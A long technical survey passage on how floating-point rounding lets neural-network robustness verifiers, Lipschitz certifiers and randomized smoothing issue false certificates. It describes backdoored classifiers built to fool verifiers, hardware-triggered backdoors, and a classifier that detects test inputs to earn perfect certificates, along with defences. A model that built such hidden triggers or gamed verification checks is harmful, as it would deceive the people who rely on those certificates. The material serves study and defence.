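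The trigger is a top-left pixel brighter than 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the trigger is present, the network adds one to its answer, so that a 3 becomes a 4 and a 9 becomes a 0. This behaviour is arbitrary, and any other could have been planted. The top-left pixel is completely black in every MNIST image, so the test images never set off the backdoor, and the network's accuracy on them is 98.11% with or without it.

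At ε = 0.1, however, the top-left pixel can take any brightness from 0 to 0.1, and the upper half of that range triggers the backdoor. About half of the region around every correctly classified image therefore consists of counterexamples, and the true adversarial error is 100%. MIPVerify with Gurobi reported 4.38%, the same as for the clean network.

Ordinary adversarial attacks did much better than the verifier here. One that follows the network's gradient found adversarial examples for more than 30% of the images, and another, which starts from a random point, found them for more than 90%. Running such attacks alongside a verifier takes little compute and would have exposed this backdoor. But with a more complex trigger that involved several pixels, both attacks' success rates dropped below 3%, the same as for the clean network.

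The authors also tried four other verifiers. They did not tune them, and they describe the results as preliminary.

| Verifier | Single-input network | Backdoored classifier |
|---|---|---|
| ReluVal | Correct answer | Could not process it |
| Neurify | Wrong at radii above about 0.85 | "Safe" for all 1,000 images |
| nnenum | Wrong after a small change to the network | "Safe" for 180 of 980 images, "unknown" for 800 |
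| RefinePoly | Not tested | "Safe" for 33 of 980 images, undecided for the rest |

These results point to different weaknesses. Neurify's bounds included infinite and undefined values, so its false answers may come from a bug. RefinePoly combines a MILP solver with DeepPoly, a bound propagation method that its developers describe as sound for floating-point arithmetic. RefinePoly's 33 false answers suggest that the combination is not sound, although the authors could not exactly reproduce its published results on the clean network. ReluVal, the only verifier that was not fooled, propagates intervals and rounds them outward. But it rounds by a fixed amount, and the authors think an attack designed for it would probably succeed.

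Complete verifiers still depend on these solvers. *FocusBranch* (2026) presents a verifier for attacks that change only a few pixels. It uses Gurobi, "the standard choice for complete verification", for cases it cannot split further. Replacing Gurobi with α,β-CROWN made the verifier ten times slower on average in a test on the smallest network. The verifier's soundness theorem assumes that the solver is sound, but Gurobi's maker does not guarantee this. For models with whole-number variables, the company says it is "unable to provide a mathematical proof that the solution returned is truly optimal".

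### Random changes to the weights

Zombori and colleagues propose a simple defence against their attack. Before verifying a network, the user changes every weight and bias w at random by at most η|w|, where η is a small number such as 10^−9. This hardly affects trained networks. For the clean MNIST classifier, MIPVerify's results were unchanged on every test image when η was 10^−9 or 10^−6, and at 10^−3 the adversarial error changed only from 4.38% to 4.37%.

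The switch, by contrast, depends on two huge terms cancelling exactly. After the random changes, the input to C for x below 0.5 is approximately

1 + ω(u₁ + u₂ − u₃ − u₄),

where each u is an independent random number between −η and η. With η = 10^−9 and ω = 2^54, the product ωη is about 18 million, so the second term almost always dwarfs the 1. It is equally likely to be positive or negative.

If the term is positive, C is very large for inputs below 0.5, and the network gives the same labels as before. Losing the 1 to rounding no longer matters, so the verifier can find the counterexamples. If the term is negative, C is 0 for every input and the switch is always off. The verifier correctly finds no backdoor in the altered copy, but the original network still has one. A single draw therefore has only about a 50% chance of leaving a backdoor for the verifier to find.

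The user can repeat the procedure. After ten independent draws, the chance that the switch was stuck every time is about one in a thousand. Alternatively, an authority can certify the altered copy and require the supplier to deploy it. If the random changes have disabled the backdoor, the certificate then holds for the network in use.

The tests on the single-input networks, both plain and disguised, used only copies that still behaved the same way after the changes. With Gurobi, MIPVerify gave the right answer for all of them. The tests on the backdoored classifier used one altered copy for each of three noise sizes, chosen so that the backdoor still worked.

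| Largest relative change η | Test images for which MIPVerify revealed the backdoor |
|---|---|
| 10^−3 | 75.85% |
| 10^−6 | 91.03% |
| 10^−9 | 98.3% |

Any of these figures would alert a user who expected an adversarial error of about 4%. The smallest changes appear to work best, but with one copy per noise size, the differences may partly be due to chance. The correct figure is 100% in each case, so the verifier was still unsound with the defence in place, and the paper does not explain why MIPVerify missed the backdoor on the remaining images.

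The paper does not present random changes to the network as a general cure. They work against its attack because that attack relies on an exact cancellation, and the paper conjectures that other numerical attacks are possible. Random changes also don't help with borderline inputs, because the altered network has them too.

### More precise solvers

Zombori expects that using a more precise solver would only postpone the false proofs caused by rounding. Some MILP solvers can use floating-point numbers of up to 256 bits, he notes, but an attacker could respond with a larger ω. If ω were 2^240, roughly 10^72, the 1 would again be lost to rounding, and a weight that large still fits in float64, which can store values up to about 10^308.

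A few solvers avoid rounding by computing with exact fractions, but they are extremely slow because processors have no built-in support for such arithmetic. Their proofs also cover only the real-arithmetic network. If the deployed network calculates (ω + 1) − ω, rounding gives C = 0, while the exact solver proves properties of a network in which C = 1. Methods that correct an ordinary solver's bounds for rounding have the same limitation if they account only for the solver's rounding errors.

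Zombori calls this mismatch between the modeled network and the deployed one the "verification misalignment problem". He and his colleagues argue that to rule it out, a verifier would have to account for the number format and the order of every operation in the deployed network. On parallel hardware, even a single implementation may not have a fixed order, and the number of possible orders grows exponentially with the number of terms in a sum. A proof would have to cover all of them, because an attacker can also build a network that misbehaves only under some orders.

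## Networks that behave differently on different hardware and software

A supplier can also build a network with a backdoor that is triggered by the computer running it rather than by the input image. Szász and colleagues adapted the backdoor that Zombori and colleagues had used against MIPVerify so that differences in how systems round certain sums trigger it. The resulting network classifies digits normally on one system and gets almost all of them wrong on another. A verifier can certify this network without making a numerical error, because the misclassifications arise only on the system where the network is deployed.

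### Theoretical and practical soundness

A verifier that computes bounds on a network's output is theoretically sound if the bounds always contain the network's exact output in real arithmetic, and practically sound if they contain every output the deployed network can produce. Practical soundness therefore depends on the environment, meaning the number format, the order of operations, and the hardware and software settings that determine them.

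Let F_E(x) be the set of all score lists that the network can produce for input x in environment E. The set has one member if the environment always calculates in the same way, and several if the order of operations can vary between runs. For robustness, the deployed verification problem is to decide whether

for every x in the region, every s in F_E(x) and every label i: s_y − s_i ≥ 0.

The usual verification problem uses the exact scores f(x) instead of F_E(x). A verifier normally receives the network, the region and the property, but no description of E, so it can be practically sound only if its bounds cover every environment in which someone might run the network.

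Computing the proof in exact arithmetic does not help, for the same reason that exact solvers do not stop the attack in the previous section. If a neuron evaluates 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 from left to right, it outputs 0 in float32, but an exact verifier computes lower and upper bounds of exactly 1. A cruder float32 calculation that rounds the bounds outward would include the 0.

### When interval arithmetic covers a deployed sum

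Verifiers that aim for theoretical soundness often use interval arithmetic with outward rounding, or a variant of it. In Propositions 6.1 to 6.3, Szász and colleagues examine whether the resulting interval contains the deployed network's result in the simplest case, a plain sum. It does if the verifier adds the terms in the same order as the deployed network, but the interval can miss the result if the order differs.

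A verifier can reliably bound a sum computed by the deployed network if it uses the same order of additions and the same number format. Before each addition, the network has two numbers and the verifier has two intervals that contain them. The verifier adds the two lower limits and rounds down, then adds the two upper limits and rounds up. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so the network's result stays within the new limits however the deployed machine rounds it. The same reasoning applies to each later addition.

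*On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks* (Szász, 2025) illustrates the unfavourable case with a sum that can be checked by hand, 2^53 + 1 + 1 in float64. Neighbouring float64 numbers just above 2^53 are 2 apart.

| Order | float64 result | Interval with outward rounding |
|---|---|---|
| (2^53 + 1) + 1 | 2^53 | 2^53 to 2^53 + 4 |
| (1 + 2^53) + 1 | 2^53 | 2^53 to 2^53 + 4 |
| (1 + 1) + 2^53 | 2^53 + 2 | exactly 2^53 + 2 |

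In the first row, 2^53 + 1 falls halfway between two representable numbers, and the tie rule selects 2^53. The same thing happens when the machine adds the second 1, so the sum stays at 2^53. The verifier rounds outward, so it places the first sum between 2^53 and 2^53 + 2. After the second addition, the lower limit is again 2^53, and the upper limit, 2^53 + 3, rounds up to 2^53 + 4. The interval contains both the deployed result and the exact one.

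In the last row, the machine computes 1 + 1 = 2 and then 2^53 + 2. Neither step needs rounding, so even with outward rounding the interval is a single point. If the verifier uses this order and the deployed network uses either of the others, the verifier's interval excludes the deployed result, with no sign of a problem in the verifier's own calculation. The difference of 2 matters if a later neuron subtracts 2^53, because the deployed network then gets 0 where the verifier gets 2.

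One remedy would be to compute the smallest and largest results over all possible orders. Three terms can be added in 3 ways, but ten terms can be added in 34,459,425, and a neuron connected to every pixel of an MNIST image has 784 terms. Szász and colleagues conjecture that finding the order with the most extreme result is NP-hard. They have not proved this, so a fast method may still exist.

Even if true, the conjecture concerns only the tightest possible limits. The general error bound for floating-point sums holds for every order of addition and is easy to compute. For 2^53 + 1 + 1, it puts the computed result within slightly more than 2 of the exact value, which covers all three rows of the table. However, these limits are wide, so a verifier that uses them will return "unknown" more often.

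A user could also find out which order of addition the deployed system uses and give it to the verifier. *TAO* mentions a tool, FPRev, that determines this order for a given combination of hardware and software. The favourable case then applies for as long as the system keeps to that order.

### Detecting the number format

Szász and colleagues' first detector is this same neuron, which outputs 0 in float32 and 1 in float64 for any input image. The attacker can connect the backdoor so that it is active either when the neuron outputs 0 or when it outputs 1.

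Whether a verifier notices depends on how it evaluates the same sum. The table below assumes that it keeps the order as written.

| Verifier's arithmetic | Computed limits | Contains the float32 result, 0? | Contains the float64 result, 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1 to 1 | No | Yes |
| float64, rounded outward | 1 to 1 | No | Yes |
| float32, rounded to nearest | 0 to 0 | Yes | No |
| float32, rounded outward | 0 to 2 | Yes | Yes |

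Verifiers in the first two rows miss a backdoor that is active in float32, and those in the third row miss one that is active in float64. The limits in the last row cover both formats, because every float32 number is also a float64 number and float32, the coarser format, gives wider limits. But a verifier that uses these limits is also less precise on every harmless network, and changes in the order of addition can still make its guarantees wrong.

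### Detecting the order of addition

Three more detectors respond to the order of addition, each harder for a verifier than the one before. Szász's slides illustrate the principle with the sum 2^53 + 1 + 1. Two of its three possible orders lose the ones, so a verifier that doesn't know the deployed order has a fair chance of picking one of those two. If it does, its interval includes both results, and it cannot certify the network by mistake.

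The verifier's task gets harder when fewer orders of addition reveal the backdoor. Suppose a neuron adds 32 terms in float32. The 1st is 2^25, the 9th is −2^25, the 17th is 1 and the rest are zero. Adding them in order gives 1, because the large terms cancel before the 1 is added. Many processors work faster by keeping several running totals and combining them at the end. With eight totals, the 1st, 9th and 17th terms all go into the same total, so the answer is still 1. With sixteen, the 1st and 17th terms share a total and the 9th goes into another. In the shared total, 2^25 + 1 rounds to 2^25, so the combined answer is 0.

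A verifier would compute lower and upper bounds of exactly 1 for this neuron whether it added the terms in sequence or in eight partial sums. Outward rounding would not widen the bounds in either case. The verifier could detect the backdoor only by adding the terms in the one arrangement that triggers it, or by using a bound that holds for every order.

### Results with existing verifiers

The network classified 98.11% of the MNIST test images correctly with the backdoor inactive, but only 0.11% in an environment that activated it. The backdoor adds one to each answer, so the few correct answers come from images that the network would otherwise have mistaken for the digit one lower.

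Szász and colleagues tested several well-known verifiers on 100 MNIST images. Every verifier missed either the precision attack or its mirror image, and all of them missed the hardest order attack. So none of them is practically sound across environments, even those designed to be theoretically sound.

The evidence is strongest for the precision attack, because float32 and float64 are both in everyday use and a network developed in one may well run in the other. Szász and colleagues tried the hardest order attack in eight environments, and none triggered it. A certificate for the network in that attack is false if the environment may add in any order, but nobody has shown a real system on which it fails. Trusting the certificate would not have harmed a user who knew that the network would run in one of those eight environments.

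The authors also admit that the backdoors are easy to spot. A constant such as 2^24 stands out among trained weights, although the previous section described ways to disguise large weights. Testing a handful of pictures on the deployed system would also reveal an attack that ruins nearly every answer, but testing on a developer's machine with a different environment would not. An attacker could avoid detection even on the deployed system by also requiring a trigger in the picture, so that ordinary images never set off the backdoor.

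### How much real systems vary

The attacks matter because computers do not all calculate in the same way. In *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*, Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023) ran the same trained image classifiers on 75 hardware configurations (64 CPU and 11 GPU), all using TensorFlow 2.5.0. For the same model and picture, the machines produced up to 26 different lists of output probabilities.

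On CPUs, the main cause was the width of the vector instructions, which apply one operation to several numbers at once. A 256-bit instruction handles eight float32 numbers and a 512-bit instruction handles sixteen, so a chip that supports the wider kind may group the terms of a sum differently. Schlögl and colleagues found five different outputs among nine generations of Intel and AMD processors with two cores each, and the grouping of processors by output matched their vector capabilities. With 16 cores, the library gave each core a share of the work too small for the wide instructions, and only three different outputs remained. A customer who rents a larger machine of the same type can therefore get different results.

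Each CPU gave the same output every time, but on GPUs, 39 of 99 outputs were not repeatable even on the same machine. TensorFlow times several convolution routines just before processing the first picture and keeps the fastest for each layer. It times each routine only once, so a brief delay elsewhere in the computer can change which one it keeps. In 33 runs on an NVIDIA P100, TensorFlow selected six different sequences of routines, which produced four different outputs. Some of these sequences included Winograd convolution, the routine on which Jia and Rinard's attack succeeded most often.

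This kind of automatic selection still causes variation. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026) examines AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules by generating several candidates and ranking them. Recompiling the program on the same NVIDIA L4 GPU changed the top-ranked candidate in 7.3% of 300 cases. When the researchers turned off the automatic selection of routines, all 300 results were identical to the last bit.

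Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found more consistent behaviour in language models. He ran them on NVIDIA GPUs with two common software packages, without turning on deterministic settings. Outputs repeated exactly, even on different GPUs of the same model, as long as he fixed the software versions, the number format, the batch size and the way the work was divided among GPUs. The only true randomness came from "atomic" additions, in which parallel parts of the program add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. He found these only in certain routines for models with compressed integer weights.

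These results refine the idea of a stochastic environment. In Cankaya's experiments, F_E(x) usually had a single member once E was specified fully enough. He wrote a CPU program that reproduced every bit of a GPU's calculation for a complete pass through a 36-layer language model. But he had to know many details, including the batch size, which is the number of requests that a server processes together. The batch size can change from moment to moment because it depends on how many other people are using the service.

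*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* tests cuBLAS, NVIDIA's standard matrix library, by comparing the result for a single request with the result for the same request in a larger batch. It covers twelve batch sizes up to 64, six matrix shapes and three GPU models. For every shape and GPU, the results differed at eleven of the twelve batch sizes. A certificate that covered only one order of addition would therefore stop applying when a busier server used larger batches. The differences between systems are also regular enough that *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a model's output scores to identify the system that ran it.

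### When the label changes

As with the different convolution routines, such small differences rarely change the label a network gives an ordinary input. Schlögl and colleagues saw few label changes, and newer measurements show the same.

In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, Rane (2026) converted four image classifiers and one text classifier for use with four common deployment tools, then compared the converted versions with the originals on 7,854 images and 1,938 sentences. None of the 34 conversions that kept strict float32 arithmetic changed any decisions, although individual scores differed by up to 0.0045.

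Coarser number formats changed some of the labels. With TF32, the default in NVIDIA's conversion tool TensorRT, up to 9 of the 7,854 images received a different label, depending on the classifier, and with float16 it was up to 26. The largest changes came from 8-bit integers, which many developers use on phones. One 8-bit version of ResNet-50 changed 4.07% of its decisions, but its accuracy fell by only 0.15 percentage points because some changes corrected errors while others introduced them. It would be hard to detect the difference with an accuracy test, and a certificate for the original network would guarantee nothing about the converted one.

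Rane's result is reassuring for someone who runs an ordinary float32 network on ordinary pictures. It does not establish practical soundness, which also concerns the inputs an attacker would search for. In an example from a slide by Schlögl and colleagues, a network's confidence in the label "Shirt" for one picture of a garment was 0.98742348 on two Intel processors and 0.98742346 on an AMD processor. After a search for an input near the decision boundary, the label was "Shirt" on the Intel processors, with a confidence of 0.50000011, but "Coat" on the AMD processor.

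Möller, Pirch and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends*, constructed inputs that a network labels differently depending on which library performs the matrix calculations, such as Intel's MKL or Apple's Accelerate. They showed that this is possible even with integer inputs. Ordinary image files store pixels as integers, so such inputs can consist of values that a camera could record.

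An attacker may be able to change a classifier's output without changing its input. Shanmugavelu and colleagues ran a second program on the same GPU that only multiplied matrices. The extra load changed the order in which atomic additions finished, and the researchers could steer the result by tuning the size of the matrices. For points on the boundary of their linear classifier, they obtained the label they wanted at least 82.7% of the time. Dividing the GPU among several users also changed the order of additions, but limiting its power had little effect. Another user's workload on a shared cloud machine could therefore have the same effect by accident.

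The researchers then tried this on graph neural networks, which classify items by combining information from linked items and depend heavily on atomic additions. In one test, they first altered the inputs with a conventional adversarial attack, which left an average of 316 of 500 classified correctly. Adding the background load reduced this to 303. They counted an input as misclassified only if the load changed its label in at least 75% of 1,000 runs. The paper reports a largest loss of 4.6% for this test, but 13 inputs out of 500 is 2.6%. On unaltered inputs, the average fell only from 405 to 403. The effect is small, but a robustness test that ran each input once would not have revealed it.

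In all these experiments, nobody had tampered with the network. Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) showed in *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* that someone who can modify a network can make it label a chosen picture differently on two GPU models, without the very large weights that Szász and colleagues' detectors rely on. The attack starts from a natural difference between chips. When the researchers added 10,000 terms of 0.0001 each as part of a matrix multiplication, an NVIDIA A100 returned about 0.99999994 and an H100 about 0.99999905.

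The attack modifies a network so that two GPUs give a chosen picture different labels. It alternates between two steps. The first adjusts the weights by ordinary training so that the picture lies almost exactly on the decision boundary, while the rest of the network changes as little as possible. The second generates 256 variants of the network. Half of them reorder the weights in a way that leaves the function unchanged in exact arithmetic, and the other half flip five bits in the weights. The attacker runs the variants on both GPUs and keeps one for which the labels differ. In float32, this worked in at least 94% of attempts on three image classifiers, except for one pair of devices that computed identical results. The modified networks kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance.

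This attack is much harder to see in the weights, but it is less of a problem for verifiers. The chosen picture sits at the decision boundary, so a tiny change to it can alter the label even in exact arithmetic. A verifier should therefore find a counterexample at any ordinary radius and fail to certify the picture. Szász and colleagues' network, by contrast, can have a wide margin in the environment the verifier assumes and still give the wrong answer in another environment.

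A single step of further training on clean data disabled most of these backdoors, leaving 5.98% working in one classifier, 0.34% in another and none in the third. This training changes the weights, so a user who needs a certificate has to verify the network again afterwards. Changing the environment was less reliable. Larger batches disabled some backdoors but had almost no effect on others, and running the network in mixed precision left between 10% and 25% of them working.

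## False certificates from smoothing and Lipschitz methods

Some certification methods compute a safe radius for each input from a short formula, instead of searching the network or bounding its neurons one by one. This makes them fast enough for much larger networks. The proofs behind these formulas assume real numbers, and researchers have used rounding to obtain false certificates from them, even though a short calculation leaves less room for error. In this section, distance means Euclidean distance.

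### The distance to a linear boundary

The simplest formula applies to a linear classifier, which gives one label if w·x + b is positive and another if it is negative. The distance from x to the decision boundary is

R = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖,

where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. No input closer than R has a different label, and some inputs just beyond R do. The radius is exact, so it has no slack to absorb an error.

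Let w = (1, 1, 1), b = 0 and x = (1, 1, 1). The true radius is 3/√3 = √3, or about 1.73205081. In float32, √3 rounds down to 1.73205078. Dividing 3 by this number gives slightly more than √3, which rounds up to 1.73205090. The point (−10^−8, −10^−8, −10^−8) has the other label and is about 1.73205082 from x. This is within the computed radius, so the certificate is false.

To search for such points, Jin and colleagues move from x straight towards the boundary by exactly the computed radius. They then sample many neighbouring inputs by shifting each coordinate of this perturbation by up to two representable floating-point numbers. The attack succeeds if one of these inputs is still within the computed radius but has a different label from x.

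Measuring that distance also involves rounding, so they use two threat models. In the weak model, the attacker only needs the distance computed by ordinary floating-point software to be within the radius. In the strong model, an upper bound on the true distance must be within the radius, so only success under this model proves the certificate false.

On random linear classifiers with up to 100 inputs, the attack's success rate levelled off at around 50% in the weak model and around 5% in the strong one. The paper attributes the 50% to rounding being about as likely to shrink a radius as to inflate it. The attack was also tested on 45 linear classifiers, one trained for each pair of MNIST digits. In the weak model, it found false certificates for 44 of them, with a success rate of up to 23.24%. In one case, the certified radius was 333.6087764918925 and the computed size of the change was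 333.6087764918924. In the strong model, it succeeded against only 11 classifiers, with a success rate of up to 0.16%, or about three images.

All of their attacks on neural networks use the weak model, including those on the mixed-integer verifier and β-CROWN described earlier. The highest rate, 60.76%, came from a network they trained to have only positive weights and biases in its hidden layers. This keeps every ReLU active and makes the network linear, so the attacker knows exactly which direction to move the input.

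As a defence, Jin and colleagues propose computing the radius in interval arithmetic with outward rounding and reporting the lower limit of the final interval. In the example above, this gives about 1.73205066, which is below √3. On the random linear classifiers, the defence reduced the attack's success rate to 0% in both threat models. They did not test it on neural networks, and their theorem covers only rounding in the certifier's calculation, not in the deployed classifier.

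### Certifying a vote over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier into one with a certifiable radius by taking a vote. To classify a picture, the user makes many copies, adds random noise to every pixel value in each, runs the original classifier on all of them, and takes the most common label. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the winning label's probability under this noise is p, and p is above one half, the smoothed classifier gives the same label everywhere within

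R = σ Φ^−1(p).

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ^−1 is the inverse of Φ. For p = 0.99, Φ^−1(p) is about 2.33, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is about 1.16.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved this in 2019. Moving the picture by a distance d also moves the cloud of noisy copies around it, but the old and new clouds overlap, which limits how much the vote can change. The worst case is a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to the move. The winning label's probability then drops to Φ(Φ^−1(p) − d/σ), which stays above one half as long as d is less than R.

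The proof assumes almost nothing about the original classifier, which is why smoothing works for very large networks. But nobody can compute p exactly, so the user estimates it from a sample of votes and puts a lower confidence limit into the formula. Researchers usually allow a 0.1% chance that this limit is too high. The sampling takes a lot of computation. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying 50,000 ImageNet photographs with up to 100,000 votes each took more than 1,500 GPU-hours.

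Jin and colleagues also attacked smoothing and reported success rates of up to 21.11%, but rounding was probably not the cause. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, could not reproduce the result. They object that the attack counted any simple majority against the certified label as a success, although a narrow majority in a sample may be due to chance. The attack also tried many candidates for each picture, which made a chance majority more likely. The figures support this objection. More votes reduce sampling error but not rounding error, and at the noise level that produced the 21.11%, the rate fell to 4.79% when the number of votes rose from 100 to 10,000.

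### Rounded noise reveals the original picture

Voráček and Hein found a different weakness, which does not depend on sampling luck. Their simplest example takes one number x and uses a fixed constant a. The original classifier is

F(x) = 1 if (x − a) + a = x, and 0 otherwise.

In exact arithmetic the condition always holds, so F is constant and any radius would be correct. In floating point, it tests whether x could be the result of adding some number to a.

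Arithmetic with three significant decimal digits shows why. Let a = 0.824 and let the noise be 0.0123. If the original input is a, the noisy copy is 0.8363, which rounds to 0.836. Subtracting a gives 0.012, and adding it back gives 0.836, which matches the noisy copy, so F is 1. If the original input is 0, the noisy copy is 0.0123. Subtracting a gives −0.8117, which rounds to −0.812. Adding a back gives 0.012, which is not 0.0123, so F is 0. F differs because rounding removes the last digit of the noise when the noise is added to 0.824, but not when it is added to 0.

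The experiment used a = 210/255, σ = 0.5 and a sample of 100,000 noisy copies. Around a, practically every copy gave 1, and the formula certified a radius of 1.26. The tighter confidence limit that researchers normally use would have given a radius of 1.9. Around 0, only 46% of copies gave 1, so the smoothed label there is 0. This counterexample is only 0.82 from a, so far inside the certified region that subtracting a small safety margin from the radius would not exclude it.

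The failure comes from rounding when the machine adds noise to the input. The theorem requires the distributions of noisy copies of two nearby inputs to overlap heavily. In floating point, many of the noisy values that can arise from one input cannot arise from the other.

For a single pixel value, the overlap is still large. Voráček and Hein found that for σ = 1 and most brightnesses, a change of at most two grey levels could reduce the chance that a noisy version of the old value was also a possible noisy version of the new one to below 99%. But a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values. If half of them allow such a change, the chance that an entire noisy copy of one picture could also have come from the other is at most 0.99^1536, or about 2 × 10^−7. Even 100,000 votes on noisy copies of one picture would therefore give almost no information about the other, unless one assumes something about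 the classifier.

### A perfect certificate for CIFAR-10

To show what a dishonest supplier could do, Voráček and Hein divided the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five and took the first 500 test images from each group. They then built a classifier that checks whether its input could be a noisy copy of one of these 1,000 images. If so, it returns that image's correct label. Otherwise, it decides based on a single pixel value.

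Standard smoothing certifies all 1,000 pictures at a radius of 3, yet each has a counterexample within a distance of 1. Lowering almost every pixel value by one grey level stops the classifier from matching the picture, and a large change to the one remaining value then decides the label. Some of the altered values fall outside the range of a valid image, but the certificate is meant to cover those inputs too.

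This classifier is useless on new pictures. A supplier could hide that by using it only when its vote is nearly unanimous and an ordinary network otherwise. If the supplier knew the test pictures in advance, the combined system would earn excellent certificates on them and still behave normally in use. Voráček and Hein compare this to the diesel scandal, in which cars detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. The trick can be built from standard linear layers and ReLUs, but it will probably stop working if some steps run in float32 and others in float64.

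They found no sign that ordinary trained networks behave like this. Their evidence is about what an adversary could do with the standard procedure, and they argue for replacing it because a sound version adds almost no overhead.

### Drawing the noise as whole numbers

The repaired procedure avoids adding floating-point noise to the picture. Digital images store brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the procedure also makes the noise a whole number of grey levels:

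1. Before certifying anything, the program computes the probability that normal noise would round to each possible number of grey levels. It uses as many digits as it needs for this.
2. For each pixel value, it draws a random 64-bit integer and uses these probabilities to convert it into a number of grey levels.
3. It adds this number to the pixel value. Both are integers, so the sum is exact. Results far outside the normal brightness range are cut off at a fixed limit.
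4. It classifies the noisy copies, counts the votes and applies the usual formula.

A 64-bit integer occasionally falls exactly on the border between two noise values. The program can detect this and count that copy as a vote against the label.

The result is a sound certificate for a classifier that first rounds its input to whole grey levels. Smoothing treats this classifier as a black box, so the certificate also covers floating-point rounding inside the network, as long as the votes come from the system that will run the classifier. But the classifier's answers must not depend on earlier inputs. Voráček and Hein mention a program that returns 0 for its first million calls and 1 after that, which would defeat any sampling procedure.

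They measured the time per picture on one GPU:

| Dataset and votes per picture | Standard procedure | Repaired, same noise for all pictures | Repaired, new noise for each picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 100,000 votes | 9.82 s | 9.87 s | 31.70 s |
| ImageNet, 10,000 votes | 8.65 s | 8.67 s | 129 s |

Reusing the noise keeps each certificate valid, but an unlucky sample may cause several certificates to fail together. In the main CIFAR-10 comparison, the repair changed the share of pictures certified at any given radius by at most 0.4 percentage points. On the one-number example, the repaired procedure certified a radius of 0.6, which correctly excludes the point at 0.82.

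For inputs that are not whole numbers, the user can round the input to a fine grid, certify the rounded version, and subtract the distance between the two from the radius. For a CIFAR-10-sized image and a grid with steps of 1/1000, this reduces the radius by less than 0.03.

The procedure still relies on a fair source of random bits. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, attacked standard smoothing through its random number generator. They changed one bit in every 64 from the default generator in NumPy, a widely used Python library, which misstated the certified robustness by a factor of up to 81. The altered generator still passed the randomness tests recommended by the US standards agency NIST. Exact arithmetic would not have prevented this. Voráček and Hein recommend a cryptographically secure generator, whose output no practical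 test can distinguish from true randomness, but the user would still have to make sure nobody had tampered with it.

### The Lipschitz check

Lipschitz certification avoids sampling by limiting how fast the network's scores can change. Let m(x) be the margin between the winning label and a competing one. A Lipschitz constant L for this margin is a number such that

|m(x) − m(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for all inputs x and x′.

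The margin m(x) can fall by at most Lε within a distance ε of x, so the certifier approves x if m(x) > Lε for every competing label.

*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) derives L from the weights. The spectral norm of a layer's weight matrix is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. A ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so the product of the hidden layers' spectral norms bounds the factor by which those layers can increase the distance between two inputs. L is this product multiplied by the length of the difference between the two labels' output weight vectors.

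For the two-pixel network, the hidden layer computes x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ and has a spectral norm of 2. The output layer contributes a factor of √2, so L is 2√2, or about 2.83. At (0.5, 0.5) the margin is 0.3, and the check certifies radii up to about 0.106. The nearest input with the other label is about 0.212 away, twice as far. The method underestimates robustness because it assumes that every layer stretches its input by the maximum amount. Such underestimates are typical, and they might seem large enough to cover small rounding errors.

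Rounding can also produce a false certificate by making the Lipschitz constant L too small. Tobler and colleagues examined an earlier certifier by Leino, Wang and Fredrikson and found that it computed an L of 0 for networks with very small weights. Their example network multiplies its single input by about 10^−38 to score one label and by about −10^−38 to score the other. Calculating a norm involves squaring the weights, and float32 rounds squares this small to 0. If L is 0, any positive margin passes the check at any radius, even though the network gives every negative input a different label from every positive one.

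Tobler and colleagues therefore wrote a certifier that computes with exact fractions and used a program verifier to prove its code correct. The proof assumes that the network also computes in real arithmetic, a limitation they point out. Murray later tested whether this assumption could lead to false certificates.

### Why caution does not absorb rounding

Murray's first search starts from a test image and uses a standard adversarial attack to find a point across the decision boundary. It then repeatedly halves the segment between the two points until it has two very close inputs with different labels, where the certifier approves one at a radius that includes the other. Finally, it tries to move the two inputs further apart. Murray stopped after finding 30 such pairs for each of the three naturally trained networks. He checked every distance in exact arithmetic, so these results meet the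 standard of Jin and colleagues' strong threat model.

The radii depend on the number format in which the network runs:

| Format | Radii of the false certificates |
|---|---|
| float16 | about 4 × 10^−4 to 9 × 10^−3 |
| float32 | about 4 × 10^−8 to 2 × 10^−6 |
| float64 | about 10^−16 to 5 × 10^−15 |

To see why such pairs exist, let m̂ be the margin that the deployed network computes and e = m̂ − m its rounding error. The certifier uses m̂(x), because that is the output it receives. A nearby input x′ refutes the certificate if m̂(x′) is negative, which is equivalent to

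e(x) − e(x′) > [m̂(x) − Lε] + [Lε − (m(x) − m(x′))].

The first bracket is the amount by which x passed the check, which can be almost zero for a borderline input. The second is the amount by which Lε overstates the real fall in the margin. It is at most 2Lε, so it shrinks with the radius. Rounding errors do not shrink with the radius, and at a small enough ε they can exceed the sum of the two brackets.

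In the two-pixel network, the check allows for a fall of 2.83ε, while the true fall is at most about 1.41ε. At ε = 0.1, the slack is at least 0.14, far more than any likely rounding error. At ε = 10^−9, if x′ lies in the worst direction, the slack is only about 1.4 × 10^−9, less than the gap between neighbouring float32 numbers near 0.3. A larger L would only move the problem to a smaller radius. Murray notes that the deployed network is not a Lipschitz function, because rounding can change its output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are.

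### Standard radii and tampered networks

Murray found no counterexample for these networks at the radii people use. He tested radii of 0.3 for MNIST, 0.25 for Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and 0.141 for CIFAR-10. He ran an adversarial attack with 200 steps and five restarts from every certified test picture, about 22,500 in all. He rounded the result of each step to a valid 8-bit image and ran the float32 network on it.

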